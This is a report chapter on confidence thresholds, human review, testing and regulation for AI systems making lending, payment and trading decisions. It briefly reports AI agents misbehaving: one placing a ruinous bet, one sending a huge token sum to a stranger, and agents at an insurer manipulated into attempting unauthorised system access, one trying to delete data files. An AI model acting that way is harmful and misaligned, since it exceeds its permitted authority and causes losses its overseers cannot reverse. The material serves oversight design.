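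Conformal prediction sets a threshold with a guaranteed error rate, provided that future cases resemble past ones. It works with any model that gives probabilities, even if they are badly calibrated. Suppose the lender will accept a 10% error rate and has 99 past loans with known outcomes that it did not use to build the system. For each loan, it notes the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. If the model gave repayment 80%, the lender notes 80% for a borrower who repaid and 20% for one who defaulted. It then sorts the 99 figures from highest to lowest and uses the 90th, which might be 35%, as the threshold. For each new applicant, it keeps every outcome to which the model gives at least 35%.

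| Applicant | Chance of repaying | Chance of default | Outcomes kept | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92% | 8% | Repays | Approve |
| B | 58% | 42% | Both | Pass to a loan officer |
| C | 20% | 80% | Defaults | Decline |

The guarantee comes from ranking. If the new loan resembles the old ones, its figure is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined list. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the top 90, and if it is, the outcomes kept include the one that will happen.

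This guarantee is weaker than it seems. The 10% error rate is an average over all applicants, including those like B, for whom the software can't be wrong because it kept both outcomes. If 400 of 1,000 applicants are like B, all 100 expected errors fall on the other 600, and the error rate among automatic decisions is about 17%. The average can also hide differences between groups: if a fifth of applicants are self-employed, the method could be right for 95% of employees and only 70% of the self-employed and still meet its target. The target also counts loans rather than dollars, so the errors could fall on the largest loans.

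Past loans don't fully resemble new applications either, because they leave out the applicants the lender turned down, who were probably riskier. A guarantee based on approved loans therefore doesn't strictly cover everyone who applies.

### When the market changes

A recession breaks the assumption that future cases resemble past ones. Suppose the model predicted repayment for all 400 loans in its most confident group, and eight borrowers defaulted. If a recession triples defaults, 24 of the next 400 will default, and the error rate will rise from 2% to 6%. The model's confidence will stay the same unless the application files show signs of the recession, so the software won't pass more cases to a person than before. The lender may not notice until months later, when borrowers start missing payments.

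Adaptive versions of conformal prediction adjust the threshold as results come in. After an error, the software requires more confidence or keeps more outcomes, and after a correct prediction it makes a smaller adjustment the other way. This can hold the long-run error rate near its target even when conditions change. It suits forecasts of tomorrow's prices much better than three-year loans, because a lender could approve thousands of loan applications before the first results came in.

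Lenders can respond sooner by watching the inputs. If applicants' incomes or debts start to differ clearly from those in the past data, the software can stop deciding automatically until someone retests the threshold. This won't catch a recession that affects borrowers after they apply.

A correct long-run error rate doesn't limit the loss in any one year. An average default rate of 2% over ten years could mean 0.5% in nine years and 15.5% in the tenth, which could bankrupt the lender.

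## Human review and when to require it

When software refers a loan decision or payment to a person, that person's time costs money, and they can miss the model's error or overturn a correct decision. Whether a case is worth reviewing therefore depends on the reviewer's cost and accuracy as well as on the model.

### When a review pays for itself

Suppose a model wants to approve a loan, and there is a 2% chance that this is a mistake that would cost the lender $5,000. Without a review, the expected loss is $100. A reviewer who stops 60% of such mistakes saves $60 of that on average, so a review that costs $25 leaves the lender $35 better off. In general, a case is worth sending to a person if

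error probability × loss × catch rate > cost of review

The catch rate is the share of wrong decisions that the reviewer stops, and it determines how large a potential loss has to be before a review makes sense. If a review costs $25 and the error probability is 2%, the review breaks even at a loss of about $2,080 for a reviewer who catches 60% of mistakes and $5,000 for one who catches 25%.

This formula assumes that the reviewer never overturns a correct decision. Suppose the reviewer wrongly refuses 3% of good borrowers, and each refusal costs the lender $800 in lost profit. The table shows the result for 1,000 loans that the model would approve.

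| | Number of loans | Effect on the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Bad loans the reviewer stops (60% of 20) | 12 | +$60,000 |
| Good loans the reviewer refuses (3% of 980) | about 29 | −$23,520 |
| Cost of the reviews | 1,000 | −$25,000 |
| **Net gain** | | **+$11,480** |

The reviewer refuses more than twice as many good loans as bad ones, but the lender still gains because a bad loan costs much more than a good loan refused. The gain disappears if the share of good borrowers refused rises from 3% to about 4.5%. Correct decisions outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1 here, so a small increase in unnecessary refusals can cancel the savings from catching bad loans. As models become more accurate, this ratio rises and review becomes harder to justify for ordinary cases.

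The same calculation can be used to decide when a second reviewer is worth paying for. If the first reviewer catches 60% of mistakes, 0.8% of the loans still contain one. A second, equally good reviewer who works independently would save another $24 per loan, just under the $25 cost. If each mistake lost $50,000 instead, the second review would save $240 per loan. It therefore makes sense to require two people to approve only the largest payments, provided the second doesn't simply trust the first, which would leave the catch rate at 60%.

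The formula relies on expected value, so it doesn't work for losses that a firm could not survive. A one in 100,000 chance of losing $2 million gives an expected loss of $20. A review that catches 60% of mistakes would save $12, so by the formula it isn't worthwhile at $25. A firm with $2 million in capital should still not let an agent take that action alone. Review isn't enough protection either, since the reviewer would miss 40% of the mistakes. A hard limit should block the action first, and a person should have to raise the limit deliberately.

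### Choosing which cases to send

A firm rarely knows the probability of error in a single case, so it decides when to require review using proxies for that probability or for the size of the loss. The usual triggers are a large amount, low confidence, something new about the case, and an irreversible action. The next table applies the formula to four invented payments, again assuming a 60% catch rate and a cost of $25 per review.

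| Payment | Chance of error | Loss if wrong | Saving from review | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 to the usual payroll provider | 0.01% | $10,000, because most is recoverable | $0.60 | Amount |
| $30 refund after an unclear request | 40% | $30 | $7.20 | Low confidence |
| $3,000 to a supplier with new bank details | 5% | $3,000 | $90 | Novelty |
| $6,000 in cryptocurrency to a known address | 1% | $6,000 | $36 | Irreversibility |

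Only the last two are worth reviewing, and a rule that sends every payment above $10,000 to a person would miss both. Amount is still a reasonable trigger, because software can calculate it without relying on the model and a large payment usually involves a larger possible loss. But like a cap on order size, this trigger misses a large sum split into small payments, so the software should add up related payments over a day or a week.

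Confidence is the review trigger that depends most on the model. It works only if the model makes more errors when its confidence is low, and tests of research agents on simulated investment returns show that this may not hold. An agent that has misread its balance can also be very confident about a disastrous payment. Low confidence is a good reason to send a case to a person, but a large or irreversible payment shouldn't skip review just because the model is confident.

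Requiring review when an agent does something new can catch some of these confident mistakes. Software can check whether the agent has paid this recipient, used this tool or traded this kind of asset before. This works less well when the agent often does new things. Lobstar Wilde regularly sent money to strangers, so a trigger based on new recipients would have fired for every small gift, and its owner might have stopped reading the requests before the expensive one arrived.

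Irreversibility is easier to define than novelty, because a firm can list in advance which of its payment methods allow a recall. But it doesn't measure how likely an error is, so it works best together with amount. A firm could multiply the amount by the share it would expect to lose after attempting recovery, and send the payment to a person if the result exceeds a set figure. That gives $10,000 for the payroll payment above and $6,000 for the cryptocurrency transfer. Factoring in a rough error probability from past payments of each type would then rank the transfer above the payroll payment.

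### Automation bias

Automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, lowers the catch rate. A reviewer who approves everything has a catch rate of zero and still costs $25 a case. If the model is right 98% of the time, that reviewer's decisions are also right 98% of the time, so a manager who looks only at accuracy won't notice that the reviewer catches no errors.

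More careful reading does not necessarily solve the problem. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues ran two experiments in which people judged answers from GPT-4, an older model, after being told it was usually but not always right. In one, participants read long answers and then searched the web to verify the claims. They became more confident in the answers afterwards, even when the answers were wrong. Structured guidance from the same model on how to check its claims did not help overall.

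The other experiment had 192 participants and used difficult questions, of which the model answered 75% correctly. Participants estimated the probability of each answer before and after a conversation with the model. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but again not overall. A lender's model that is wrong in 2% of cases would leave much less room for such a gain than one that is wrong in 25%, so the method probably suits only cases where an error would be very expensive. The participants were also members of the public answering questions outside their expertise, whereas a loan officer should have more relevant knowledge.

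Whether human review helps may depend on the reviewer's expertise. In an earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people working with a language model outperformed both the model alone and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and concluded that participants had probably succeeded by answering the questions they already knew and deferring to the model on the rest. On factual questions, participants who went beyond a single exchange with the model were less likely to be right. Relying on the model only for what reviewers don't know stops working as models come to know everything their reviewers know.

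A wider review by Vaccaro and colleagues, which Recchia and colleagues summarise, covered 106 experiments published from 2020 to 2023. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, and the losses were in making decisions rather than creating content. The combination usually beat both when people outperformed the AI, but adding a person usually made the result worse when the AI was better. The average shortfall disappeared when only the studies from 2022 and 2023 were counted, so it may not hold for newer systems.

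Better explanations can make people's judgments less accurate, because they persuade people of wrong answers as well as right ones. Recchia and colleagues describe an experiment by Khan and colleagues in which a model argued for an answer that was correct only half the time. People agreed more often with stronger models, and so judged less accurately. A loan officer who reads a model's fluent case for approval faces a similar problem, because the model can also write one for denial.

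### Scores, recommendations and overrides

Some of the best evidence on how officials use risk scores comes from US courts, where judges decide whether to release defendants before trial and on what conditions. Many states give judges an algorithm's prediction of how likely a defendant is to miss court or commit another offence. Like a lender, a judge has to act on a forecast about a person before anyone can know whether it is right.

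A recommendation can change decisions even if it adds no information. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that the recommendations changed judges' decisions even when the risk predictions stayed the same.

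Albright suggests that recommendations changed the personal consequences of certain decisions. A judge might, for instance, expect less blame for releasing someone if the system had recommended it. This effect is different from trusting the system too readily, and training people to understand the score wouldn't remove it. A bank that displays "approve" next to a 3% default risk may therefore get more approvals than one that displays only the 3%. A bank that wants an independent opinion from its staff should leave out the recommendation and make clear that they won't be penalized for reasonable disagreement.

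The evidence on overrides, where a person rejects the algorithm's advice, is discouraging but easy to misquote. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) says that most overrides by lenders are no better than random or favour groups that are already advantaged, but the study it cites for this is about bail judges. That study, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most made overrides no better than random. The data came from a single US city, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*.

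This is difficult to measure because nobody learns what a detained defendant would have done if released, so the researchers had to develop new statistical methods to compare judges with the algorithm. Lenders have the same problem, since they don't learn whether the applicants they turn down would have repaid.

In the loan example, a reviewer who overturned 10% of approvals at random would stop 10% of the bad loans, saving $10 per case, and refuse 10% of the good ones, losing about $78 per case. Including the $25 cost of the review, the lender would lose about $93 per case reviewed.

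The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm on accuracy and fairness when they overrode it. Angelova and colleagues found suggestive evidence that these judges made more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and were less likely to overreact to striking events. In a separate randomised trial of a pretrial risk score, the score's recommendations did not make judges' cash bail decisions more accurate, but replacing the judge with the score, or with a language model, gave less accurate decisions.

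Judges and loan officers differ in their training, incentives and information, so the 90% figure is not an estimate for banks. The reason the good judges succeeded should apply better to lending. A loan officer who has visited a borrower's factory has information the model lacks. An officer who only rereads the documents the model already processed has no such advantage in predicting default, but may still catch a plain mistake, such as a quarterly figure in place of an annual one. Review is therefore more likely to help when the reviewer can verify a fact than when the reviewer has to make another prediction.

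### Withholding the answer or flagging it

When a model is uncertain, a firm can hide its prediction and let a person decide alone, or show the prediction with a warning. Sargeant and colleagues call the first selective abstention and the second selective friction. They measure uncertainty by entropy, which for a prediction with two outcomes is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

where p is the probability of one outcome. Entropy is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when it gives each outcome 50%. A threshold of 0.81 would pick out applicants with a predicted default risk between about 25% and 75%. With only two outcomes, this ranks cases in the same order as the model's confidence does.

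Hiding uncertain predictions from officers prevents automation bias, but it also puts applicants through two different procedures. Applicants from groups with thin or incomplete credit records tend to get more uncertain predictions, so more of them wait for a manual review, where the outcome depends on which officer handles the file. Under the UK's Equality Act, a rule that applies equally to everyone can still be unlawful indirect discrimination if it disadvantages a protected group, unless the lender can show that it is a proportionate way to reach a legitimate aim. Sargeant and colleagues argue that showing the prediction with a warning is easier to defend, because every applicant goes through the same process and the officer still sees the prediction. Better calibration or separate thresholds for different groups might also reduce the disadvantage.

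The paper's argument for warning officers about uncertain predictions is legal, and it leaves open whether the warnings lead to better decisions. An officer may ignore the warning or read "uncertain" as "risky". The most serious risk it describes is that an officer will refuse an applicant whom the model tentatively rates as low risk. If officers do this more often to people from some groups, the warning harms the applicants it was meant to protect.

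General warnings seem especially unlikely to work. When the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing, it required five written cautions with every report, including one that some studies had questioned how the tool classified minority offenders. Sargeant and colleagues doubt that these cautions make judges sceptical, because judges have little ability to evaluate the tool and are still swayed towards the score they have just seen. A caution that appears on every file also doesn't help reviewers tell a doubtful case from a sound one.

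A lender can use a model's prediction and still get an independent opinion by having the loan officer decide first. The officer reads the file, records a provisional decision with a reason, and only then sees the model's prediction and any warning. The officer can then change the decision but has to explain why. This takes longer than approving a finished recommendation, so a lender might require it only for expensive cases and a random sample of the rest. The lender can also use the random sample to compare this process with ordinary review. If officers agree with the model on 85% of files when they decide first and on 98% when they see its prediction first, much of the extra agreement is probably deference, although some may come from useful information in the model's output.

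### Conditions for a useful review

A bank can measure the catch rate by planting files with known errors in the normal queue, without telling the reviewer which they are, and counting how many the reviewer finds. The software must block planted payments even if the reviewer approves them. The bank should also include difficult files where the model's decision is known to be right, because a reviewer who refuses everything would find every planted error.

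Small tests measure a reviewer's catch rate only roughly. If a reviewer finds 12 of 20 planted errors, the measured rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. With 60 of 100, the range narrows to about 50% to 70%. Planted errors must also resemble real ones. A payment with three extra zeros is easier to spot than a debt the model left out of a ratio, so a test made of absurd amounts will overstate how well review works. Reviewers who know that some files contain planted errors also have a reason to keep looking.

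Human review can lose its value when reviewers have too many cases. At $50 an hour, a $25 review takes half an hour, so one person can do 16 in an eight-hour day. Suppose the bank doubles that to 32 and the catch rate falls from 60% to 25% as a result. In the earlier loan example, the loss prevented each day would drop from $960 to $800. Recchia and colleagues cite a systematic review that found automation bias gets worse under a heavier mental load. The unread warnings at Citigroup are an extreme case of the same problem. If the queue grows, the firm should raise the threshold for review, hire more people or slow the agent down, rather than let each review get shorter.

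Reviewers also need the power to refuse. The FSB's June draft describes meaningful oversight as requiring enough "ability, authority, and incentive to intervene", and suggests performance measures that reward the quality of a reviewer's decisions. An employee whose bonus depends on the number of loans completed has an incentive not to intervene. The draft also recommends that the staff who built a system not monitor it after launch. It suggests looking for reviewers who consistently approve an agent's proposals unchanged, since they may have stopped checking them. A high approval rate isn't proof of this, because the proposals may be good, but planting errors in some of them can show whether the reviewer is checking.

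The file has to contain the information a reviewer would need to disagree. An escalation with no useful explanation, like many of those in Santander's test, leaves the reviewer to investigate the case from the beginning. A good payment request shows the payment's value, the recipient, the balance before and after, whether the payment is reversible, and which trigger caused the escalation. Software should fill in these details from the firm's own records. If Lobstar Wilde had asked its owner to approve "a gift of about $300", the owner might well have agreed. A request that showed the market value of all 52 million tokens would have been much harder to approve by mistake.

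An approval should apply only to the exact action the reviewer saw, so that the agent can't change the recipient or amount afterwards. Approvals of trades should also expire after a short time or a set price move, because a purchase that makes sense at $50 may not at $60. The firm also has to decide what happens when no reviewer responds. The safe default for a payment is not to send it, but the firm should authorize some trading orders in advance if they only reduce risk.

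### What authorities ask for

Agents are already common enough to make these choices urgent. In a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, reported in TechCentral's *FSB urges banks to rein in AI agents* (2026), 52% of respondents in the financial sector said they were actively adopting agents, but most of these (29% of all respondents) were still running pilots. The figures cover uses such as customer service and back-office work, so they don't show how many firms let an agent move money without approval.

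The FSB's June draft sets out several forms of oversight, which differ in when the person acts.

| Form of oversight | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | Approves every decision | Health insurance claims |
| Human-on-the-loop | Steps in periodically or when something triggers an alert | A chatbot passes a frustrated customer to staff |
| Human-in-command | Sets the agent's limits and how much it may do alone | Highly autonomous agents |
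| Kill switch | Stops the system or reduces what it can do | Algorithmic trading |
| Contestability | Reconsiders a decision after an appeal | A customer disputes a loan refusal |

Unlike a kill switch or an appeal, prior human approval guarantees that a person sees each decision before it takes effect. The draft warns that the risks from agents can "materialise at great speed", which is a good reason not to rely on a kill switch for payments. An appeal helps a customer who was wrongly refused a loan, but it doesn't help a bank that has made a loan it should have refused.

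For agents that handle transactions, especially with customers' money, the draft proposes that one or two people approve any transaction above a value that each firm chooses. It also suggests having a person make the payment, so that the agent has no direct access to the payment system, and keeping a record of everything the agent did. For actions other than payments, it recommends human approval when they are high-risk or go beyond the original task. Under these proposals, review depends on the amount and, to some extent, on the novelty of the action.

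The final guidance of 15 October 2026 goes further. According to CNA, the FSB now considers more intensive human oversight critical in higher-risk uses and asks for clear triggers based on risk. A single dollar threshold is clear but can track risk poorly, as the four payments above show. A firm that follows the final guidance should therefore be able to explain why its triggers pick out the cases most likely to cause a serious loss.

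The payment software has to enforce the approval step from outside the agent, because a manipulated agent could skip a request for approval. The FSB's guidance describes tests at a large life insurer in which people could manipulate agents into trying to enter systems without permission, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). One agent tried to delete data files. All 12 of the FSB's recommended practices are voluntary, and smaller firms can adapt them to lower risks.

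The EU's AI Act, which is binding law, classes most systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals as high-risk and requires them to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for these duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

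UK law gives lenders an incentive to add nominal human review. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, firms may make most significant decisions about people entirely by machine, but they must tell the person and let them comment, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. These safeguards apply only if the decision had no "meaningful human involvement". Sargeant and colleagues point out that a lender could try to avoid them by having an employee approve every model output. The applicant might then lose the right to a real review. They recommend that firms record the model's uncertainty, whether the system raised a flag, and why the reviewer agreed or disagreed. They think written reasons are probably the strongest protection against rubber-stamping, though researchers have not yet established which kinds of record improve the decisions.

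## Testing before deployment

Testing with simulated money can find some of the failures that written reasons would reveal only after the system had begun to make real decisions. Conventional software tests run each case once, but a language model's answers can differ between runs and its most expensive failures are rare, so its tests have to be larger and more varied.

### What to test and what to measure

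A firm should test the whole system, including the prompt, tools, coded limits and reviewers, because parts that work separately can fail together. Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct function for sizing football bets and then placed a ruinous bet without calling it. A test of the function alone would have missed this failure. The system can pass a test even when the model makes a mistake, for example if the payment software refuses a $50,000 payment that the model wrongly proposed. The firm should still record the proposal, because only one control prevented a loss.

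Each test case needs several runs. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, compared runs of the same trading agent that differed only in the random seed, the number that starts a program's sequence of random choices. The returns of two runs differed by 5.2 percentage points on average. The best and worst of the models tested on 2026 data were only 8.7 points apart, so a ranking based on one run of each could easily be wrong.

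A firm should look at a system's worst result and the average of its worst few, as well as its overall average. Suppose one system gains $100 in each of 99 trials and loses $5,000 in the hundredth, while another gains $49 every time. Both gain $49 on average, but the first loses an average of $920 in its five worst trials.

The test cases should include reworded and reordered versions of the same request, and prompts that push the model towards a known bias. Some cases should leave out a document, switch off the price feed or include a forged invoice. In these cases, the model should often stop or ask a person, so a test that counts only completed tasks would score the safest behaviour poorly. At Citigroup, a missing price produced a believable figure on the trader's screen, and a test with the price feed switched off could have revealed this.

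### How little a clean record proves

Suppose a system fails in a fraction p of cases, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

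p ≈ 3 / n

This is a 95% upper bound. If the true failure rate were any higher, fewer than 5% of tests of this length would finish without a failure.

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate could be as high as | Failures in 10,000 decisions at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

A system that passes all 300 test trials could still fail in 100 of 10,000 decisions, because the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 1%. One failure in the 300 would raise that bound to about 1.6%.

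Repeating the same cases can make the evidence look stronger than it is. If each case either always passes or always fails, running 100 cases three times each provides only 100 independent trials, so the upper bound on the failure rate is 3%, not the 1% that 300 trials would give. Repeated runs are useful for measuring how much the answers vary, but testing how the system handles a wider range of situations requires new cases.

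A firm can learn more from the same number of trials by deliberately testing dangerous conditions. Suppose one real decision in 1,000 follows a crash that erases part of the agent's memory, as happened to Lobstar Wilde. A random sample of 300 cases has a 26% chance of including such a crash. If the firm instead runs 300 varied trials that all begin with one, and none fails, the failure rate after a crash is probably below 1%. Crashes would therefore cause fewer than one failure per 100,000 decisions. This method works only for dangers that someone has thought to test.

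No affordable test can show that a disastrous error will never happen, but capping the possible loss from each action makes a modest test much more useful. After 300 clean trials, a payment agent could still make 100 bad payments in its next 10,000, and without a cap any one of them could empty the account. A $50 cap on each payment would limit the total loss from those 100 payments to at most $5,000. The firm can test the cap separately with payments just above the limit, missing prices and simultaneous requests. Because the cap is ordinary code, it should give the same result every time under the same conditions.

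### High scores and wrong decisions

A financial decision often depends on a chain of calculations in which each step changes the next. *RiskReason* (Yousefi, Gharegozlou et al., 2026) contains 205 invented problems about credit, liquidity, collateral and capital, including 30 with especially long chains. In one, a bank holds $60 million of bonds, and a rise in interest rates reduces their value by $3.744 million. The bank has pledged the bonds as collateral for a loan, so it must cover the shortfall in cash. This leaves it with too little cash, and it borrows $1.244 million. The borrowing restores its cash but raises its debt to 4.04 times its equity, above its limit of 4. A model that stopped after restoring the cash would miss this breach.

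Eleven model configurations each attempted every problem once. Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved 90.2%, GPT-6 Astra 88.2% and GPT-6 Sol 87.3%. Three more configurations scored at least 80%, and five smaller open models scored between 6% and 45%. Some errors would have led to bad decisions even though much of the work was right.

| Model | Task | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Check a default risk against a 15% alarm level | Calculated the correct stressed risk, 23.6%, but compared the unstressed 13.4% and reported no breach |
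| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | Apply a loan covenant | Changed the interest rate in the wrong quarter |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | Keep track of debt | Added a $12 million principal payment to the debt instead of subtracting it |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | Restore a bank's capital | Proposed asset sales that left the capital ratio at about 5.6%, below the required 6% |
| DianJin-R1-7B | Calculate a permitted payout | Got 24 of 25 figures right but allowed $2.4 million instead of $0.4 million |

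Most of these examples come from small models, but the leading models made similar mistakes. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna calculated that a bank's capital was falling and still accepted a claim that it was getting stronger. The payout error also shows the danger of giving every figure equal weight when scoring. A score of 96% would look excellent even though the one wrong figure was the amount of money that could leave the company.

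The overall scores probably understate how often the best models reached the right decision. An answer passed only if every required part was correct, so some failed because of a missing label or a different sign convention. Several reference answers are also in doubt. Models attempted each problem only once, so the results don't measure how reliably a model repeats a correct answer. Claude solved 28 of the 30 long problems, which is compatible with a true failure rate of about 1% to 22%.

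*RiskReason* also tests models rather than complete systems. A few lines of code could compare the capital ratio after the proposed sales with the 6% minimum and reject the plan. A check for the covenant error would be harder to write, since the code would also need the correct date of the interest rate change. A bank could use problems like these to decide which checks to write, then rerun the problems with the checks in place.

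### Trading tests on years the model has read about

Trading firms test a strategy by replaying past prices and news, a method called backtesting. A language model's training data often covers the same years, so it may include what happened next. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual stocks had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any market data. It named the right direction 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. The correlation between its ranking of the moves and the actual ranking was 0.69, but only 0.25 for periods after its training data ended.

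*Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this kind of memory might inflate returns. It tested five published trading-agent designs, all using GPT-4o, on six months of 2021 and six months of 2024, before and after the model's training data ended in October 2023. The market rose by almost the same amount in both periods, 13.8% and 13.4%, but the agents' total returns were 50% to 72% lower in the later one, and their Sharpe ratios were 51% to 62% lower.

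Memory may not explain the whole fall, since different stocks can do well in two periods with similar market returns. But a second experiment supports the explanation. When the researchers altered the news, prices or other inputs, between 69% and 82% of the agents' predictions stayed the same. Some alterations may not have justified a new prediction, but an agent that analyses its inputs should have changed its predictions more often. *Look-Ahead-Bench* (2026) also found that standard models' alpha, the return not explained by market exposure, fell by more than 15 percentage points outside the training period, while models designed to exclude knowledge of the future stayed stable.

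Training otherwise similar models with and without later text gives a more direct comparison. In *DatedGPT* (2026), access to later text raised one model's average portfolio return from 0.283% to 0.330% and its Sharpe ratio from 3.20 to 3.65. A second model's return rose by about 10% and a third's by 64%, while a fourth showed no such pattern. These effects are mostly smaller than the drops in *Profit Mirage*, perhaps because the models were small and had memorised less.

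Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, tried to suppress the memory while the model was running. Their software calculates the model's scores for the next piece of text twice. One calculation uses the market data, and the other uses only the company, the date and an instruction to recall what happened. It then combines them:

adjusted score = (1 + α) × score with data − α × score from memory

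The software raises α when the model seems unusually confident about a particular company on a particular date. In tests on five famous US stocks from 2010 to 2020, this cut Qwen2.5-14B's returns by 45% on average and Phi-4's by 19%. The largest average cut among five models was 67%. The method barely changed the three largest models' returns in 2025, after the models' training had ended. This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the method makes no adjustment when it finds no sign of memory. It made none to Phi-4 on any day in 2025, so Phi-4's returns could not change.

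Simpler remedies did not work in this experiment. The researchers ranked 11 small models by their historical results and compared that ranking with their 2025 ranking. The average correlation was 0.78 without any remedy. It fell to 0.55 when they replaced company names with labels and to 0.48 when they added a stronger warning against using future knowledge. Subtracting the memory scores raised it to 0.85. These correlations are rough because they rest on only one later year and one run per model, but they give a firm no reason to assume that hiding the names solves the problem.

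Information about the future can also enter through the test data. Wang tested a simple rule that bought after good company news and bet on a fall after bad news. When the test matched news to prices by date, the rule gained 0.32% per trade. When the rule waited until the next market open after the news appeared, it lost 0.067% per trade. The difference came mainly from 178 headlines that appeared after the market closed, which the first test treated as available before the close.

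The choice of stocks can leak information too. Wang's list contains 56 companies that are large today. Investing equally in all of them would have gained 40% in 2020, compared with 17% for a fund that follows the S&P 500, partly because the list leaves out companies that later shrank. An agent could therefore seem skilful just by spreading its money across the list.

A firm can plant leaks of future data to test whether its leak check works. Wang's check replaced all prices and news after a chosen day with random data, then confirmed that nothing the agent had seen up to that day changed. It caught all 48 planted leaks when the chosen days were days the agent traded, but with fixed days it missed every one-day leak in the 2026 data.

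After controlling for these leaks, Wang found no statistically significant alpha in any of 91 runs by six models. Backtests can still show how an agent responds to a control. An instruction to hold 30% cash in uncertain markets reduced one agent's stock allocation by about 30 percentage points in all six comparisons. That result depends much less than returns do on whether the model remembers which stocks rose.

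The cleanest test of a model's profitability uses only the months after its training data ends. There are few such months, and a newer model usually has a later cutoff, so each upgrade can shorten the clean test period just when the firm needs it to test the new model.

### Releasing in stages

Real cases include situations that no test designer imagined, so a firm should give a system real authority gradually.

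| Stage | What the system can do | What the stage can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Handle invented or past cases with simulated money | Situations nobody thought to include |
| Shadow running | Decide real cases, with only the human decision taking effect | Consequences of the system's own actions |
| Small live limits | Act on real cases under low caps | Behaviour with larger sums |
| Wider use with monitoring | Act within its normal limits | Losses that occur before anyone notices a problem |

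In shadow running, the most useful cases are those where the system and the loan officer disagree. If they disagree on 4% of 5,000 applications, a second officer can review those 200 files without knowing which decision came from the system. The second officer should also check a sample of the other files, because the system and the first officer may have made the same mistake. Shadow running an agent that makes payments also requires a simulated balance. Otherwise the account balance the agent reads will never reflect its own decisions, and an error like Lobstar Wilde's may never appear.

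The first live stage should cap total payments as well as each payment. With a $50 cap per payment and a $2,000 cap overall, a complete failure loses at most $2,000. The firm should decide in advance how many error-free decisions it requires before raising either cap, so that it doesn't raise them too soon after a lucky start. It should also raise the caps in steps and retest at each one, because some models become more or less risk-averse as the sums grow.

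Monitoring takes time to detect a rare failure. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions a week, 1% of them are wrong, and the firm checks a random 50 each week. Each weekly sample has about a 39% chance of including an error. On average, the firm would take about two and a half weeks to find the first error, and by then the system would have made roughly 250. The firm can shorten this by checking more of the large or unusual decisions, and by having software stop the system when refusals, losses or payments to new recipients rise sharply.

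Rollback means returning to the previous version of a system. A firm can do this only if it has kept the old model, prompt, tools and settings, and if the supplier still offers the old model. Rollback doesn't recover payments already sent. The firm needs a separate list of what the faulty version did, so that staff can reverse what they still can.

PYMNTS's *OCC Brings Agentic AI Into Bank Examinations* reports a law firm's warning that a supplier can add AI features or switch the underlying model under an existing contract. The lawyers recommend that banks require notice of material changes and set up a process for approving them. The bank should then run its saved test cases on the old and new versions and examine every decision that differs. Even if the old version had no failures in 3,000 trials, that is little evidence about how the new one will perform. The bank should treat the new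 version as a new system and return to shadow running or low caps until it has passed its own tests.

### What bank regulators require

US regulators' current guidance to banks on testing models does not cover generative AI. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced guidance from 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies tell banks to rely on their existing risk management for such tools. The definition of a model also excludes simple rule-based software, so the guidance does not cover a plain spending cap around a language model either.

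The OCC's new guidance, *Model Risk Management* (2026), says that it is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets and that supervisors won't criticise a bank just for not following it. In 2025 the OCC had already told community banks that the earlier guidance did not require them to validate their models every year.

Many of the principles would still suit a language model. The agencies recommend testing on data from periods that the developers did not use, monitoring performance after launch and validating products from outside suppliers. If a bank urgently needs to use a model before validation is complete, they suggest limiting its use or monitoring it more closely. The same reasoning supports small live limits.

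On 4 November 2026 the OCC partly filled the gap with a framework for its examiners on generative and agentic AI, which it calls "super intelligence". According to National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"*, the OCC recognises that conventional validation may not be enough for systems whose answers vary or whose suppliers often change them. It encourages testing with hostile inputs and checking whether similar prompts produce different behaviour. It also suggests banks consider automatic shutdowns, limits on how often an agent can act, and fallback procedures.

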